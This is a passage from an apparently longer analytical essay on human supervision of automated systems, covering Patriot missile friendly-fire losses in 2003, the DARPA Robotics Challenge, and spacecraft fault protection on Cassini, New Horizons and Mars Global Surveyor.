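Even a rare error mattered because there were so many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 flights, but those two made up 18% of the eleven Patriot engagements. With the same number of enemy missiles, reducing that share to 1% would have required shooting down no more than one aircraft per 450,000 flights or so.

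The missing IFF reply explains part of the Tornado's loss. Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder, which should have sent the reply, and the British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But the British board listed the Tornado's fault as one of eight contributory factors, and five of the others concerned Patriot's software, rules, training, procedures and communications. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in general, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

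Isolation contributed to the loss of the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had no link to headquarters that might have identified the aircraft as friendly. Isolation is a less simple explanation for the loss of the F/A-18, because the units that shot it down were in contact, and this reinforced their mistaken belief that they had detected a missile. Radars that interfere with each other do not provide independent sightings, so their agreement was weak evidence that the missile was real. A useful check would have had to come from a different kind of source, such as a flight plan or an airborne radar.

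Training and trust are hard to separate because the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system. The British board found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and rely on the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as almost a whole day of boredom "followed by one minute of panic". According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing acknowledged that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let officers' awareness of other air traffic decline. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

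### What the veto was worth

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He writes that officials would describe a system as under human control even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

The crew had a minute to stop the engagement, more than twenty times the average takeover time in the driving experiments, so slow reactions do not explain the Tornado's loss. But they had almost no information that could have changed their minds. They did check for an IFF reply, but the computer had already used the lack of one to classify the track, so the check could not expose its mistake. Their best option was to wait for new evidence, but waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real, and they had been trained to fire early.

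Keeping the launchers on standby on 2 April gave people less control than it appeared to. Nothing could fire until somebody acted, but the action was a change in the launchers' status, which the officer could order without realising that it would release a missile. The only remaining veto was to abort the missile in flight. That was possible for only a few seconds, during which every report reaching the command centre agreed with the computer.

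Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better, given how little time and information they had. That seems right about the F/A-18 but too pessimistic about the Tornado, since the British board thought a short delay would probably have been enough. A crew that knew descending aircraft could look like anti-radiation missiles would have had a reason to delay. Still, Hawley himself came to think it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a complex system reliably, so better training can only be part of the answer.

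### The case for automatic fire

Failing to stop a ballistic missile can be far worse than losing an aircraft. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software prevented the interception of a Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A late approval by an operator would have had the same result.

In 2003 none of the ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable, and judged the missile defence a substantial success. It noted that a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks. Hawley agrees that people who insist on checking each missile could be overwhelmed when many arrive at once.

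The expected-value method from earlier gives an idea of how strong this case is. Patriot units engaged ten tracks that the system had classified as ballistic missiles, and nine were real. Suppose that a missile left alone kills five people on average and that a mistaken launch kills two (both numbers are invented). The expected harm per track is then

holding fire: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 deaths

firing: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 deaths

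Firing is clearly better than doing nothing. Checking first might be better still, but even a perfect check would prevent at most 0.2 deaths per track. If checking took so long that the battery missed more than about 4% of the real missiles, it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

The argument for speed against ballistic missiles gives much less support to automatic fire at supposed anti-radiation missiles. The one such track that Patriot units engaged was the Tornado. One case proves little about the error rate, but the argument clearly doesn't justify using the same broad rules for every target. Patriot also doesn't have to engage every missile. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that units did not engage six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

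Requiring human approval does not prevent every mistake either. In 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about four minutes after it appeared on radar. The crew made that decision themselves and had several times as long as the Patriot crew. Confusing displays contributed to their mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending.

### What changed after the war

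After the second loss, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Every launch now needed specific permission from an Air Force controller. Hawley points out that getting permission often takes too long against a ballistic missile, so the change in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

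The British board's recommendations also addressed the aircraft. The head of the RAF's Strike Command wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure.

The Defense Science Board called for more control by Patriot crews, which would require new software, displays and training. The Army developed new software. It also recognised that two people in a van were no longer enough, and tried out a larger command post. In a 2006 test, however, friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still far too common. The soldiers had not reached the required standard in training, so the test could not show how well the new design would work with a skilled crew.

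By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions, and it taught crews to question the computer's classifications, using incidents like those of 2003. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

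### What US policy asks of human judgement

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) replaced a 2012 version. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. The US government told United Nations talks in 2018 that human judgement means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not include manual control of it.

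Patriot's automatic mode is "operator-supervised" under the directive, meaning that it can select and attack targets by itself while a person is able to intervene. Senior officials must normally review autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend staffed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. US policy therefore largely accepts the case for automatic fire against missiles.

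Those systems must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, adequate training and controls that trained people can readily understand. The controls must show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The launch of 2 April 2003, set off by an order to get ready, would be hard to reconcile with those requirements. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive also requires people to use such weapons with appropriate care and within the rules of engagement. That rule alone would not have saved the Tornado, because its attackers followed their rules of engagement.

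These requirements may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid rewrite, including shorter testing and less room for human judgement. Senator Gallego's office (2026) published questions that included how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems. Shorter testing would weaken the stage at which the Army first learned that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, although in 2003 that warning had not reached the crews who needed it.

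## Disaster robots supervised over a failing link: the DARPA Robotics Challenge

People who supervise a disaster robot may be far away from it, unlike the Patriot crews, who sat close to their machine, and they see only what comes through a radio link or a cable. This was a serious difficulty at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors. On the second day, workers who tried to open a vent valve by hand at reactor 1 had to turn back because of the radiation, and they had no robot that could open it for them.

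In April, operators steered two tracked PackBot robots into the reactor buildings and measured radiation, temperature and oxygen. A Japanese robot, Quince, later climbed stairs and surveyed upper floors. Radio did not carry well through the thick concrete, so Quince trailed a communication cable. In October the cable failed, and the robot's supervisors had to abandon it on the third floor of a reactor building.

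Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma (2018), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, call the robots' contribution at Fukushima "largely ineffectual". That seems fair for repairs but harsh on the radiation surveys, which helped people plan where they could work. In 2012, DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a contest to improve on that performance. It wanted people without expert training to be able to supervise robots, even over a slow, delayed and intermittent connection.

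### Eight tasks and a bad connection

The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Each robot had an hour to drive a small utility vehicle, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb four steps. The surprise task involved a switch on the first day and a plug on the second. Each task earned one point, and the time of the last point broke ties. Only the better of a team's two runs counted.

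The robots had no safety ropes. Their supervisors sat out of sight of the course, and people at the course could tell them only that they had scored. A team could walk out and reposition a robot that had fallen or got stuck, but at least ten minutes had to pass before it continued.

The connection was good while a robot was driving, leaving the vehicle, opening the door or climbing the stairs. The organisers degraded it for the four tasks between the door and the stairs, which counted as indoors. A fast channel from the robot opened for one second at a time, then closed for up to 30 seconds. A slow channel stayed open in both directions but carried only 9,600 bits per second. A 100-kilobyte photograph takes 83 seconds to arrive at that rate, so the slow channel could not carry live video. The interruptions to the fast channel grew shorter as the hour went on and ended after about 45 minutes,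 so that teams relying on direct remote control could still score.

*No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes a robot that normally took a 40-centimetre step every four seconds. In the longest blackout, which lasted 30 seconds, it could have walked three metres, more than the length of the rubble course, before anyone saw another picture. A robot that loses its balance falls within a second or two, so software on the robot's side of the link had to handle balance.

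The organisers used the amount of data exchanged as a rough measure of autonomy, on the reasoning that a robot that needed fewer bits to do a task in a given time was doing more by itself. But an instruction to move a hand five centimetres takes very few bits, so a person could still make nearly every decision through the slow channel. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues complain that teams made up for weak perception software by relying too heavily on people and on that channel.

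### Turning a valve

The same researchers belonged to WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University. It used an Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. The team divided the valve task as follows:

1. The supervisor sent the robot to the area around the valve. Software planned and controlled the walking.
2. The supervisor looked at a camera image and drew a line across the valve with a mouse.
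3. Software picked out the valve in the image and worked out where it was.
4. The robot put its fingers inside the wheel and turned it, while a separate program kept it balanced.
5. The task ended when the valve had made a full turn.

The team had stored some arm movements in advance. For others it used a planning program, which was slow and often proposed movements the robot could not use, so a person had to check each plan carefully before approving it. The team delegated balance to the robot in advance because no one could approve each correction.

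The division of work between supervisor and robot changed from task to task. In the driving task, people steered easily despite delayed pictures but found it hard to control the vehicle's speed by telling the robot how to press the pedal. The team therefore let the supervisor choose a speed and had software hold it.

Atkeson and colleagues report that other teams worked in broadly similar ways. When all went well, a person typically had to do no more than mark the object. But no robot could carry out an instruction such as "turn valve 204" by finding the valve and choosing a suitable method from stored plans. Spenko and his co-editors describe less autonomy, writing that teams generally left only the simplest actions, such as reaching for a valve, to the robot. The two accounts are easier to reconcile because things seldom went smoothly, so people often had to do more than mark the object.

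### The results

Twenty-three teams competed, and three completed every task. These are the better runs of the teams that matter most below:

| Place | Team | Tasks completed | Time of last point (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST | 8 | 44:28 |
| 2 | IHMC | 8 | 50:26 |
| 3 | Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 |
| 6 | MIT | 7 | 50:25 |
| 7 | WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 |
| 9 | TRACLabs | 5 | 49:00 |
| 18 | TROOPER | 2 | 42:32 |

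Four teams scored nothing. In informal tests, a person of ordinary fitness completed the course in about two minutes. In the volume edited by Spenko and colleagues, the organisers attribute the robots' slowness partly to the time people needed to understand the scene and partly to the time the robots needed to move.

Robots fell 26 times in the official runs. Only CHIMP, the tracked robot of another Carnegie Mellon team, Tartan Rescue, got up without people going out to help. IEEE Spectrum reported that it toppled sideways against the door frame, apparently because it moved its legs from an unstable position. The team had not prepared for such a fall.

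The robot's shape also affected the results. KAIST, from South Korea, won with a humanoid that could kneel and roll over flat ground on wheels at its knees instead of walking. Its win is therefore weak evidence for any particular way of sharing control.

### Human, software and hardware failures

Nobody has published a count of all the failures by cause. Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong and found that human error accounted for a large fraction of the problems. Each of the top six teams made at least one major human error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Rushing caused problems by making people careless, but the researchers found no sign that any robot fell because it was moving too fast.

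Some individual losses are better documented:

| Loss | Main cause |
|---|---|
| IHMC fell on the cinder blocks | Human: wrong walking settings for a steep step |
| IHMC fell on the stairs | Software: a programming error, made worse by hurry |
| WPI-CMU failed to cut the wall on the first day | Software: a mistake in the program's design |
| WPI-CMU failed to cut the wall on the second day | Hardware: a forearm failed |
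| MIT skipped the wall on the first day | Hardware: a fall had broken a forearm |
| AIST-NEDO fell as it left the rubble | Perception: a 4 cm error in the height of the ground |

Of the six failures, one was human, two were in software, two in hardware and one in perception. Six cases are too few to estimate proportions for the whole contest, and they probably understate the human share. MIT's team, for instance, also made errors on the day its robot broke its forearm.

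The causes were also connected. The Atlas robot entered by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) fell twice on the first day. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) attributes the fall on the stairs to a programming error combined with haste and swaying. The team thought the earlier fall had caused the swaying, in which case one human mistake contributed to both falls.

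Design contributed even to that first mistake. Atlas's ankles did not bend far enough for a long step forward and down. The team knew to change the robot's posture before such a step, but the supervisors did not realise that this step needed it. Software that compared each planned step with the limits of the ankle could have warned them. Designers might have prevented a fair amount of the contest's "human error". Longo (2026) observes in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, that people tend to blame the person nearest the machine unless an organisation assigns responsibility explicitly.

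IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU had all practised on copies of the course, yet all three discovered programming errors too late. Small differences from the practice conditions also disrupted routines that had worked at home. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

### Catching mistakes before the robot falls

IHMC used four people to supervise one robot, whereas fan-out assumes one person supervising several robots. Only the "primary operator" gave the robot commands. A "co-pilot" read out reminders from a checklist of mistakes made in practice and watched for new ones. The other two planned the run. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the rescue-robot researcher Robin Murphy had similarly found that one person could not safely fly a drone close to a damaged building while also taking photographs. Her teams used a pilot, a second person to look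 at the pictures and a third to watch for danger.

IHMC concluded from its records that a co-pilot could prevent many failures. The method's weakness is that a checklist based on past mistakes may not cover new ones. The team also automated some of the checking. When the robot pushed against something with its arm, an alarm began to beep if a measure of the robot's balance was off by about two centimetres, and beeped faster as the error grew. At four centimetres the arm stopped automatically. The supervisors no longer had to check every movement several times for a possible collision.

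On the second day IHMC went more slowly, corrected the programming error and changed how the robot climbed stairs. The team completed all eight tasks, but it made these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. IHMC also found that its robot walked faster and fell less often when people knew a fall would not end the run, which suggests that fear of a mistake can make supervision worse.

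These methods still depended on experts. DARPA had wanted robots that non-experts could supervise, but WPI-CMU's supervisors needed months of practice and made mistakes even then. Boston Engineering's evaluation of the contest (2022) linked success to high levels of technique and training, combining data from several sensors, and simulating actions before carrying them out.

### Murphy and Woods on the transfer of control

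Six years before the finals, Murphy and the human-factors researcher David Woods proposed three laws of responsible robotics as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional ones. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and its human team together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. The third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as that protection allows a smooth transfer of control to others and is consistent with the first two laws.

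A transfer of control goes badly when a machine operates alone until it no longer can, then leaves a person with a situation that is already out of control. Bainbridge had warned of the same danger in industrial plants. Murphy and Woods want the machine to hand over while the person can still do something about the problem.

WPI-CMU came close to this. Its software estimated how far outside forces were pushing the robot towards a fall. If this estimate passed a set limit while the robot was using its arms, the software cancelled the arm movement but kept the balance program running. On the second day, a forearm failed as the robot began to cut the wall. The drill jammed and pushed the robot backwards, and the software froze the arms. A supervisor then moved the robot out of danger, though the team lost the point.

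Supervisors could also start the transfer of control. When the robot put a foot across two cinder blocks instead of on one, they noticed, stopped it and worked out how to free it. They could do this because the team had chosen a slow gait that it could pause at any point. WPI-CMU was the only team that tried every task on both days without a fall or physical help, although it finished seventh.

Smooth operation therefore depended on a safe state, which for this robot meant standing still on both feet. The robot had no such position while climbing out of the vehicle. MIT and WPI-CMU both switched off their automatic fall responses for that task because neither team could find a reliable one, and WPI-CMU relied on a person to intervene.

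A lost connection is a harder test because there may be nobody to take over. On the second day, WPI-CMU unexpectedly lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes while the robot stood in front of the stairs, which only delayed it. Atkeson and colleagues understood that CHIMP crashed its vehicle after losing its connection while driving, and they thought it could easily have stopped by itself. The third law needs an added requirement that the robot make itself safe and wait if no one is there to receive control.

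There is less evidence on robots that ask for help. In TROOPER, a team led by Lockheed Martin, the supervisor named a goal, software assembled a chain of smaller tasks, and the robot could ask for guidance. The supervisor could also step in at any stage. Lockheed Martin's *Trusted Remote Operation of Proximate Emergency Robots (TROOPER)* (2015) attributes the team's eighteenth place to weaknesses in basic robot control and time lost on driving. TRACLabs, which kept people involved as much as possible, came ninth with the same type of robot. TROOPER's robot barely reached the indoor tasks, where the quality of its questions would have mattered most, so the comparison does not show that requests work badly.

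The contest was also easier than a real disaster. Teams knew most of the tasks in advance, could use as many supervisors as they liked and faced communication blackouts that followed a pattern. They could put computers beside the course, with an undisturbed link to the robot. Even so, people had to rescue nearly every robot that fell, which might have been impossible inside a damaged reactor.

### Rescue robots since the contest

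Robots have become better at exploring by themselves. In the 2021 final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, one person on each team supervised a group of robots that searched and mapped underground passages, including places that radio did not reach. Exploration is easier to delegate than turning a valve or using a drill, because it depends less on applying the right amount of force.

The rules of a current rescue-robot contest also require more independence than DARPA did in 2015. RoboCup (2026) requires robots entered as autonomous to do all their computing on board, including any mapping and victim detection, and to be able to keep moving and acting if they lose contact with the control station. Teams also earn extra points for robots that work reliably over a degraded radio link. But these rules apply to a prepared arena, where teams may map most of the course beforehand, so meeting them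 is little evidence of how robots would manage in an unfamiliar collapsed building.

At Fukushima itself, delicate work still depends heavily on people. In April 2025 the plant's owner, TEPCO, retrieved a second small sample of melted fuel from reactor 2 with a telescopic device that people operated remotely. The first retrieval, in 2024, took several attempts. Workers halted one attempt because they had put the pipes that push the device into the reactor in the wrong order, and another because the cameras stopped sending pictures.

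Drone swarms are meant to give rescuers a wider view of a disaster. Each drone follows fairly simple rules and coordinates with its neighbours, so a supervisor can direct the group without steering every drone. Humans remain responsible for deciding whom to help, but Longo points out that software has already filtered, combined and ranked what the supervisor sees. If rescuers come to assume that the screen shows everyone who needs help, they may overlook someone the drones cannot detect.

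## Spacecraft that must protect themselves before Earth can answer

The longest communication blackout at the DARPA finals lasted 30 seconds. A radio signal takes between about 6 and 45 minutes to travel to Mars and back, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, and better equipment cannot shorten the delay because the signal travels at the speed of light. The round trip to Pluto took 8 hours, 49 minutes and 3 seconds in July 2015, when NASA's New Horizons spacecraft flew past, according to *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* by Bowman (2023), who ran the spacecraft's mission operations.

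A lander takes about seven minutes to get from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground. When Mars is farthest from Earth, the signal that the descent has begun arrives about 15 minutes after the craft has landed or crashed. In *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, Morgan describes a less obvious danger to Cassini, which orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017. If a valve failed to close after the spacecraft raised the pressure in its fuel tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading got to Earth, well over an hour later. Any command would take just as long to get back.

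Most faults develop more slowly, and people can deal with them. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a design guide from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assigns a task to the spacecraft only if the ground cannot practically do it or if a response is needed within two weeks. Two weeks is far longer than any signal delay in the solar system, but people need most of that time to notice the fault, find its cause and test a remedy. They do not watch the spacecraft all the time, because antenna time is expensive, as Morgan points out, and so is staffing a control room around the clock.

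### From an odd reading to safe mode

Engineers call the automatic part of this work fault protection. It is a form of advance delegation, although people can also send up new rules after launch. On JPL's craft, a fault typically passes through these stages:

1. A monitor, which is a small piece of software, compares a measurement such as a voltage or a temperature with a threshold.
2. If the measurement is past the threshold, a counter called a persistence filter starts. One bad reading does nothing.
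3. When the count reaches its limit, the monitor requests a response, and the software begins with the mildest one available.
4. If the fault remains, harsher responses follow, such as switching to a spare unit.
5. If nothing milder will do, the craft enters safe mode.

The persistence filter delays the response slightly but prevents most nuisance activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radiation corrupts one reading in 10,000 and that a monitor takes a reading every second. Acting on single readings would cause eight or nine false alarms a day. If the monitor needs three bad readings in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance falls to one in a trillion each second, or about one false alarm in 32,000 years, with a delay of two seconds. The filter does not screen out a broken sensor that gives the same wrong reading every time. The JPL guide therefore calls for a second,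 independent detection wherever a faulty sensor could trigger a drastic response. The interfering Patriot radars could not provide such a check.

In safe mode, the spacecraft switches off everything it does not need, turns to an orientation that keeps it at a safe temperature, drops the commands it was carrying out and waits, often on a slow radio link. If priorities conflict, the guide puts the safety of the hardware first, the ability to receive commands second and the ability to transmit third. Receiving presumably outranks transmitting because people may still be able to repair a craft that sends nothing, but only if it can receive their commands. The software has the authority to stop the mission's work, but after an ordinary fault it is not allowed to restart the cancelled commands. People have to find the cause and resume the work.

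A spacecraft also needs a rule for when it can no longer receive anything. Cassini had a command-loss timer that counted down over several days and restarted whenever a command arrived. If it reached zero, the software would treat this as a failure on board and put the craft into safe mode. According to Morgan (2011), *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, the craft would then wait 15 hours while people tried to make contact, before swapping one radio part after another, pausing five to seven hours between swaps. After about 5 days and 20 hours, it would switch to its spare computer and begin again, repeating the process until a command arrived from Earth. The timer is an unusual form of advance delegation because it treats the supervisor's silence as a fault.

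The JPL guide does not require protection against design errors, sabotage or mistakes by people on the ground, and it assumes that faults come one at a time. Those exemptions look optimistic given Cassini's record. The craft entered safe mode six times between its launch in 1997 and the end of 2010. By Morgan's account, mistakes in the commands caused two of the six and cosmic rays another two. The rest came from a misaligned star sensor and an oversensitive setting, which only flight could have revealed. None began with a part wearing out. Safe mode coped with all six because it responds to symptoms and does not need a correct diagnosis.

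### Five levels on Herschel and Planck

Gaps in contact, like signal delay, are a reason to delegate emergency decisions to spacecraft. Herschel and Planck, two European space observatories launched in 2009, worked about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. A signal took only five seconds each way, but the observatories spent most of each day out of contact with any ground station. According to *FDIR variability and impacts on avionics* (Busseuil and Provost-Grellier, 2011), each had to continue its mission through any 48 hours without contact, assuming no major failure, and to survive any week without contact. (FDIR stands for fault detection, isolation and recovery, the usual European name for fault protection.)

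The engineers met these requirements with five levels of response:

| Level | Response | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Correct the fault on board, for example by resetting a unit or switching to a spare | Continue where possible |
| 3 | Safe mode: point towards Earth and keep the fast data link | Stop |
| 4 | Survival mode: point towards the Sun and use a slow data link | Stop |

Levels 0 to 2 address the 48-hour requirement, since an observatory that stopped for every glitch could lose two days of work before anyone knew. Levels 3 and 4 address the week-long requirement. As faults get worse, the spacecraft first stops observing and then drops its fast link, but it keeps its solar panels in sunlight throughout.

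By October 2011 neither observatory had needed survival mode. Herschel had switched gyroscopes after a glitch in one, and memory overflows had caused both craft to turn off or replace a star tracker, a camera used to determine orientation from the stars. Herschel did enter safe mode, but Busseuil and Provost-Grellier attributed that to erroneous monitoring of its instruments, which makes it a nuisance activation.

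Engineers divided fault handling on Europe's Meteosat Second Generation weather satellites by how soon each fault needs a response. The affected unit's hardware handles faults that need a response within five seconds. Software handles faults that can wait longer than that but less than a day, and people handle the rest.

More automation has drawbacks even when it works. On the Spacebus family of telecommunications satellites, errors by people on the ground caused all but one of the entries into safe mode, and such errors became more common as the systems grew more complex. Busseuil and Provost-Grellier warn that added complexity makes a satellite's behavior easier to misunderstand and harder to test fully.

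### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

*The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports about 170 fault-protection rules on New Horizons. On 4 July 2015, after nine and a half years of flight, those rules halted the mission's work ten days before the Pluto flyby.

That morning the team was sending the main computer its commands for the nine days around the flyby. The computer had to store them in permanent memory while compressing earlier pictures to make room for new ones. Its processor, which ran at 12 megahertz to save power, could not do both at once. The protection software checks for a regular signal, or heartbeat, from the main computer. When it could no longer detect the signal, it handed control to the backup computer and put the craft into safe mode, spinning five times a minute with no commands running.

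The signal stopped reaching Earth at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and resumed at 3:11 p.m. It took almost four and a half hours to arrive, so the backup computer had been transmitting since about 10:45 a.m., three hours before anyone knew that something was wrong.

The team knew its automation well enough to interpret the loss of contact. Nautilus' *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an extract from a book by the mission's leader, Alan Stern, and the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, describes how the engineer who had written the recovery procedure guessed that the computer had restarted. He predicted that, if so, a signal would arrive from the backup 60 to 90 minutes after the loss, and one arrived after 77 minutes. The Patriot crews had no comparable way to test what their computer was showing them.

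The flyby commands had to start around noon on 7 July. Bowman reports that the team had time for four round trips of signals between Earth and the spacecraft, three for the recovery and one in reserve. The Nautilus account gives only three in total. Stern immediately decided that the team should not try to save the observations planned for the days before the flyby commands began. The first recovery commands left at 3:40 a.m. on 5 July and restored normal communications, which were roughly a hundred times faster than the emergency link. The next set returned control to the original main computer, a switch the team had never made in flight. The spacecraft confirmed the switch at 2:43 a.m. on 6 July. The team tested the procedures on two simulators at once before sending them, and Stern and Grinspoon estimate that the recovery would have taken days longer with one.

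New Horizons lost 2 days, 22 hours and 38 minutes of planned activity to the stoppage. At NASA's briefing on 6 July, Stern said the loss was 30 of the 496 observations planned between 4 July and the end of close approach, or about 6%, according to Lakdawalla's notes in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (2015). The announcement reprinted in Vatican Observatory's *New Horizons Pluto Mission Recovered from Anomaly* puts the loss at less than 1% of the science. Both figures can be right, because the team gave little weight to observations made far from Pluto. None of the 30 was in the top-priority group.

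However, a final search for unknown moons, several times as sensitive as the previous one, never took place. Accounts also differ on whether the team recovered all the pictures that the computer was compressing when it failed. Nautilus reports that the team rescued all 63, but Bowman writes that part of one set of data was unrecoverable. Bowman's account is probably more reliable, because it is later and she managed the recovery.

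The problem began when people mistakenly scheduled two demanding tasks for the same time. Safe mode contained the error, as it had with Cassini's faulty commands.

### When stopping loses the mission

New Horizons could take three days to recover on 4 July, but a recovery that long on 14 July would have made it miss the whole flyby, because it could not slow down or come back. For the nine days around Pluto, the team therefore used an encounter mode that bars safe mode. After a fault, the software restarts or replaces whatever has failed, then resumes the list of commands at the point scheduled for the current time. Glen Fountain, the project manager, said at the briefing that this takes about seven minutes. Because of this delay, the team had planned each of the most important observations twice, seven minutes apart. Safe mode becomes available again only when a command ends the encounter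 mode or a preset time runs out.

The same reasoning determined when the sequence began. The team expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault, and most of the top-priority observations began three days before the Pluto flyby, so the sequence began seven days before it. In case the spacecraft was lost, the team also had New Horizons send home a sample of the best data from each instrument on 12 and 13 July, before the riskiest 22 hours.

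Controllers had even less choice when Cassini arrived at Saturn on 30 June 2004. Harwood (2004), in *Saturn Orbit Insertion is a time of nervous anticipation*, reports that the engine was to fire for 96.4 minutes and had to fire for more than 85 to reach any usable orbit. The spacecraft and ground times in NASA's *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline* differ by 84 minutes, the time a signal took to travel between Cassini and Earth. News that the burn had started would therefore reach Earth about 12 minutes before the burn ended, and a reply would reach Cassini more than an hour after it ended.

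In ordinary flight, a fault during an engine burn would have shut down the engine and put Cassini into safe mode, and people would have needed at least 48 hours to restore the craft. Cassini had only seven hours to complete this burn. Because stopping to wait for help would have made loss certain, while continuing with a fault only risked it, the engineers made the craft fail-operational, meaning that it would keep operating despite a fault. The JPL guide gives the general rule that completing a critical event takes priority over the spacecraft's safety.

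Julie Webster, the lead spacecraft engineer, told Harwood that the software would halt the commands, correct the fault, go back to the last marked point in the list and continue from there. If the engine had stopped, the burn would resume about ten minutes later on a second engine, because the first needed at least two hours to cool. The engineers had also turned off every monitor the burn did not need, including those for the radio and the main computer, so that a false alarm from one of them could not interrupt it.

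Before launch, engineers had judged excess tank pressure during the Saturn burn extremely improbable and had not required any automatic defence against it. A month into the flight, a pressure regulator began to leak 1,000 times faster than the worst rate they had expected from tests. The team had more than six years to respond. Morgan relates that it rearranged the burn so that a helium valve would open only 70 seconds beforehand, and sent up new software that could switch to a spare valve or regulator. The burn went ahead without a fault, so the stop-and-resume procedure, which had passed many simulations with injected faults, was never needed at Saturn.

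European engineers took a similar approach to planning ExoMars's arrival at Mars. Busseuil and Provost-Grellier describe a design that had no safe mode during the manoeuvre and kept a spare computer powered up, because the craft had to regain control within ten seconds.

Even outside such events, a spacecraft can stay in safe mode only for a limited time. JPL had allowed two weeks to recover Cassini, but once in orbit the craft needed three course corrections on every loop around Saturn, and a long pause could have sent it off its route. The team therefore added a step that switched to the main antenna an hour after safe mode began, which raised the data rate to Earth from 5 to 1,896 bits per second. In September 2007, according to The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation*, a cosmic ray cut the power to Cassini's radio amplifier and triggered safe mode two days before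 one of the largest manoeuvres of its tour, so controllers had to hurry.

### Mars Global Surveyor: a safe state that was not safe

All of this assumes that safe mode, when available, makes the spacecraft safe. A driverless car can do harm with the manoeuvre meant to make it safe, and something similar happened to Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter that lost contact with Earth in November 2006 after ten years in space.

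NASA's review board traced the loss to a correction that controllers had sent five months earlier. It went to the wrong address in the orbiter's computer memory and corrupted two settings. One limited how far the solar panels could turn, and the other aimed the main antenna in an emergency. Neither error had any effect until 2 November, when a routine command moved the panels and one of them ran up against its stop. The orbiter transmitted a series of alarms, then reported that it had stabilised before contact was lost.

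The software had treated the panel as jammed and followed its emergency procedure, which turned the craft so that the Sun shone directly on one of its two batteries. When the battery overheated, the charging software responded as if it were overcharged and reduced the current. Both batteries were probably empty within about 12 hours. Because of the other corrupted setting, the antenna did not point at Earth, so nobody could see what was happening. With a working link, controllers would have had plenty of time to respond within those 12 hours, even with the signal delay.

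The emergency procedure did not check that the craft's final orientation was thermally safe. The assumption that faults occur one at a time also failed, because a single error had damaged both the panel limit and the craft's means of reporting trouble.

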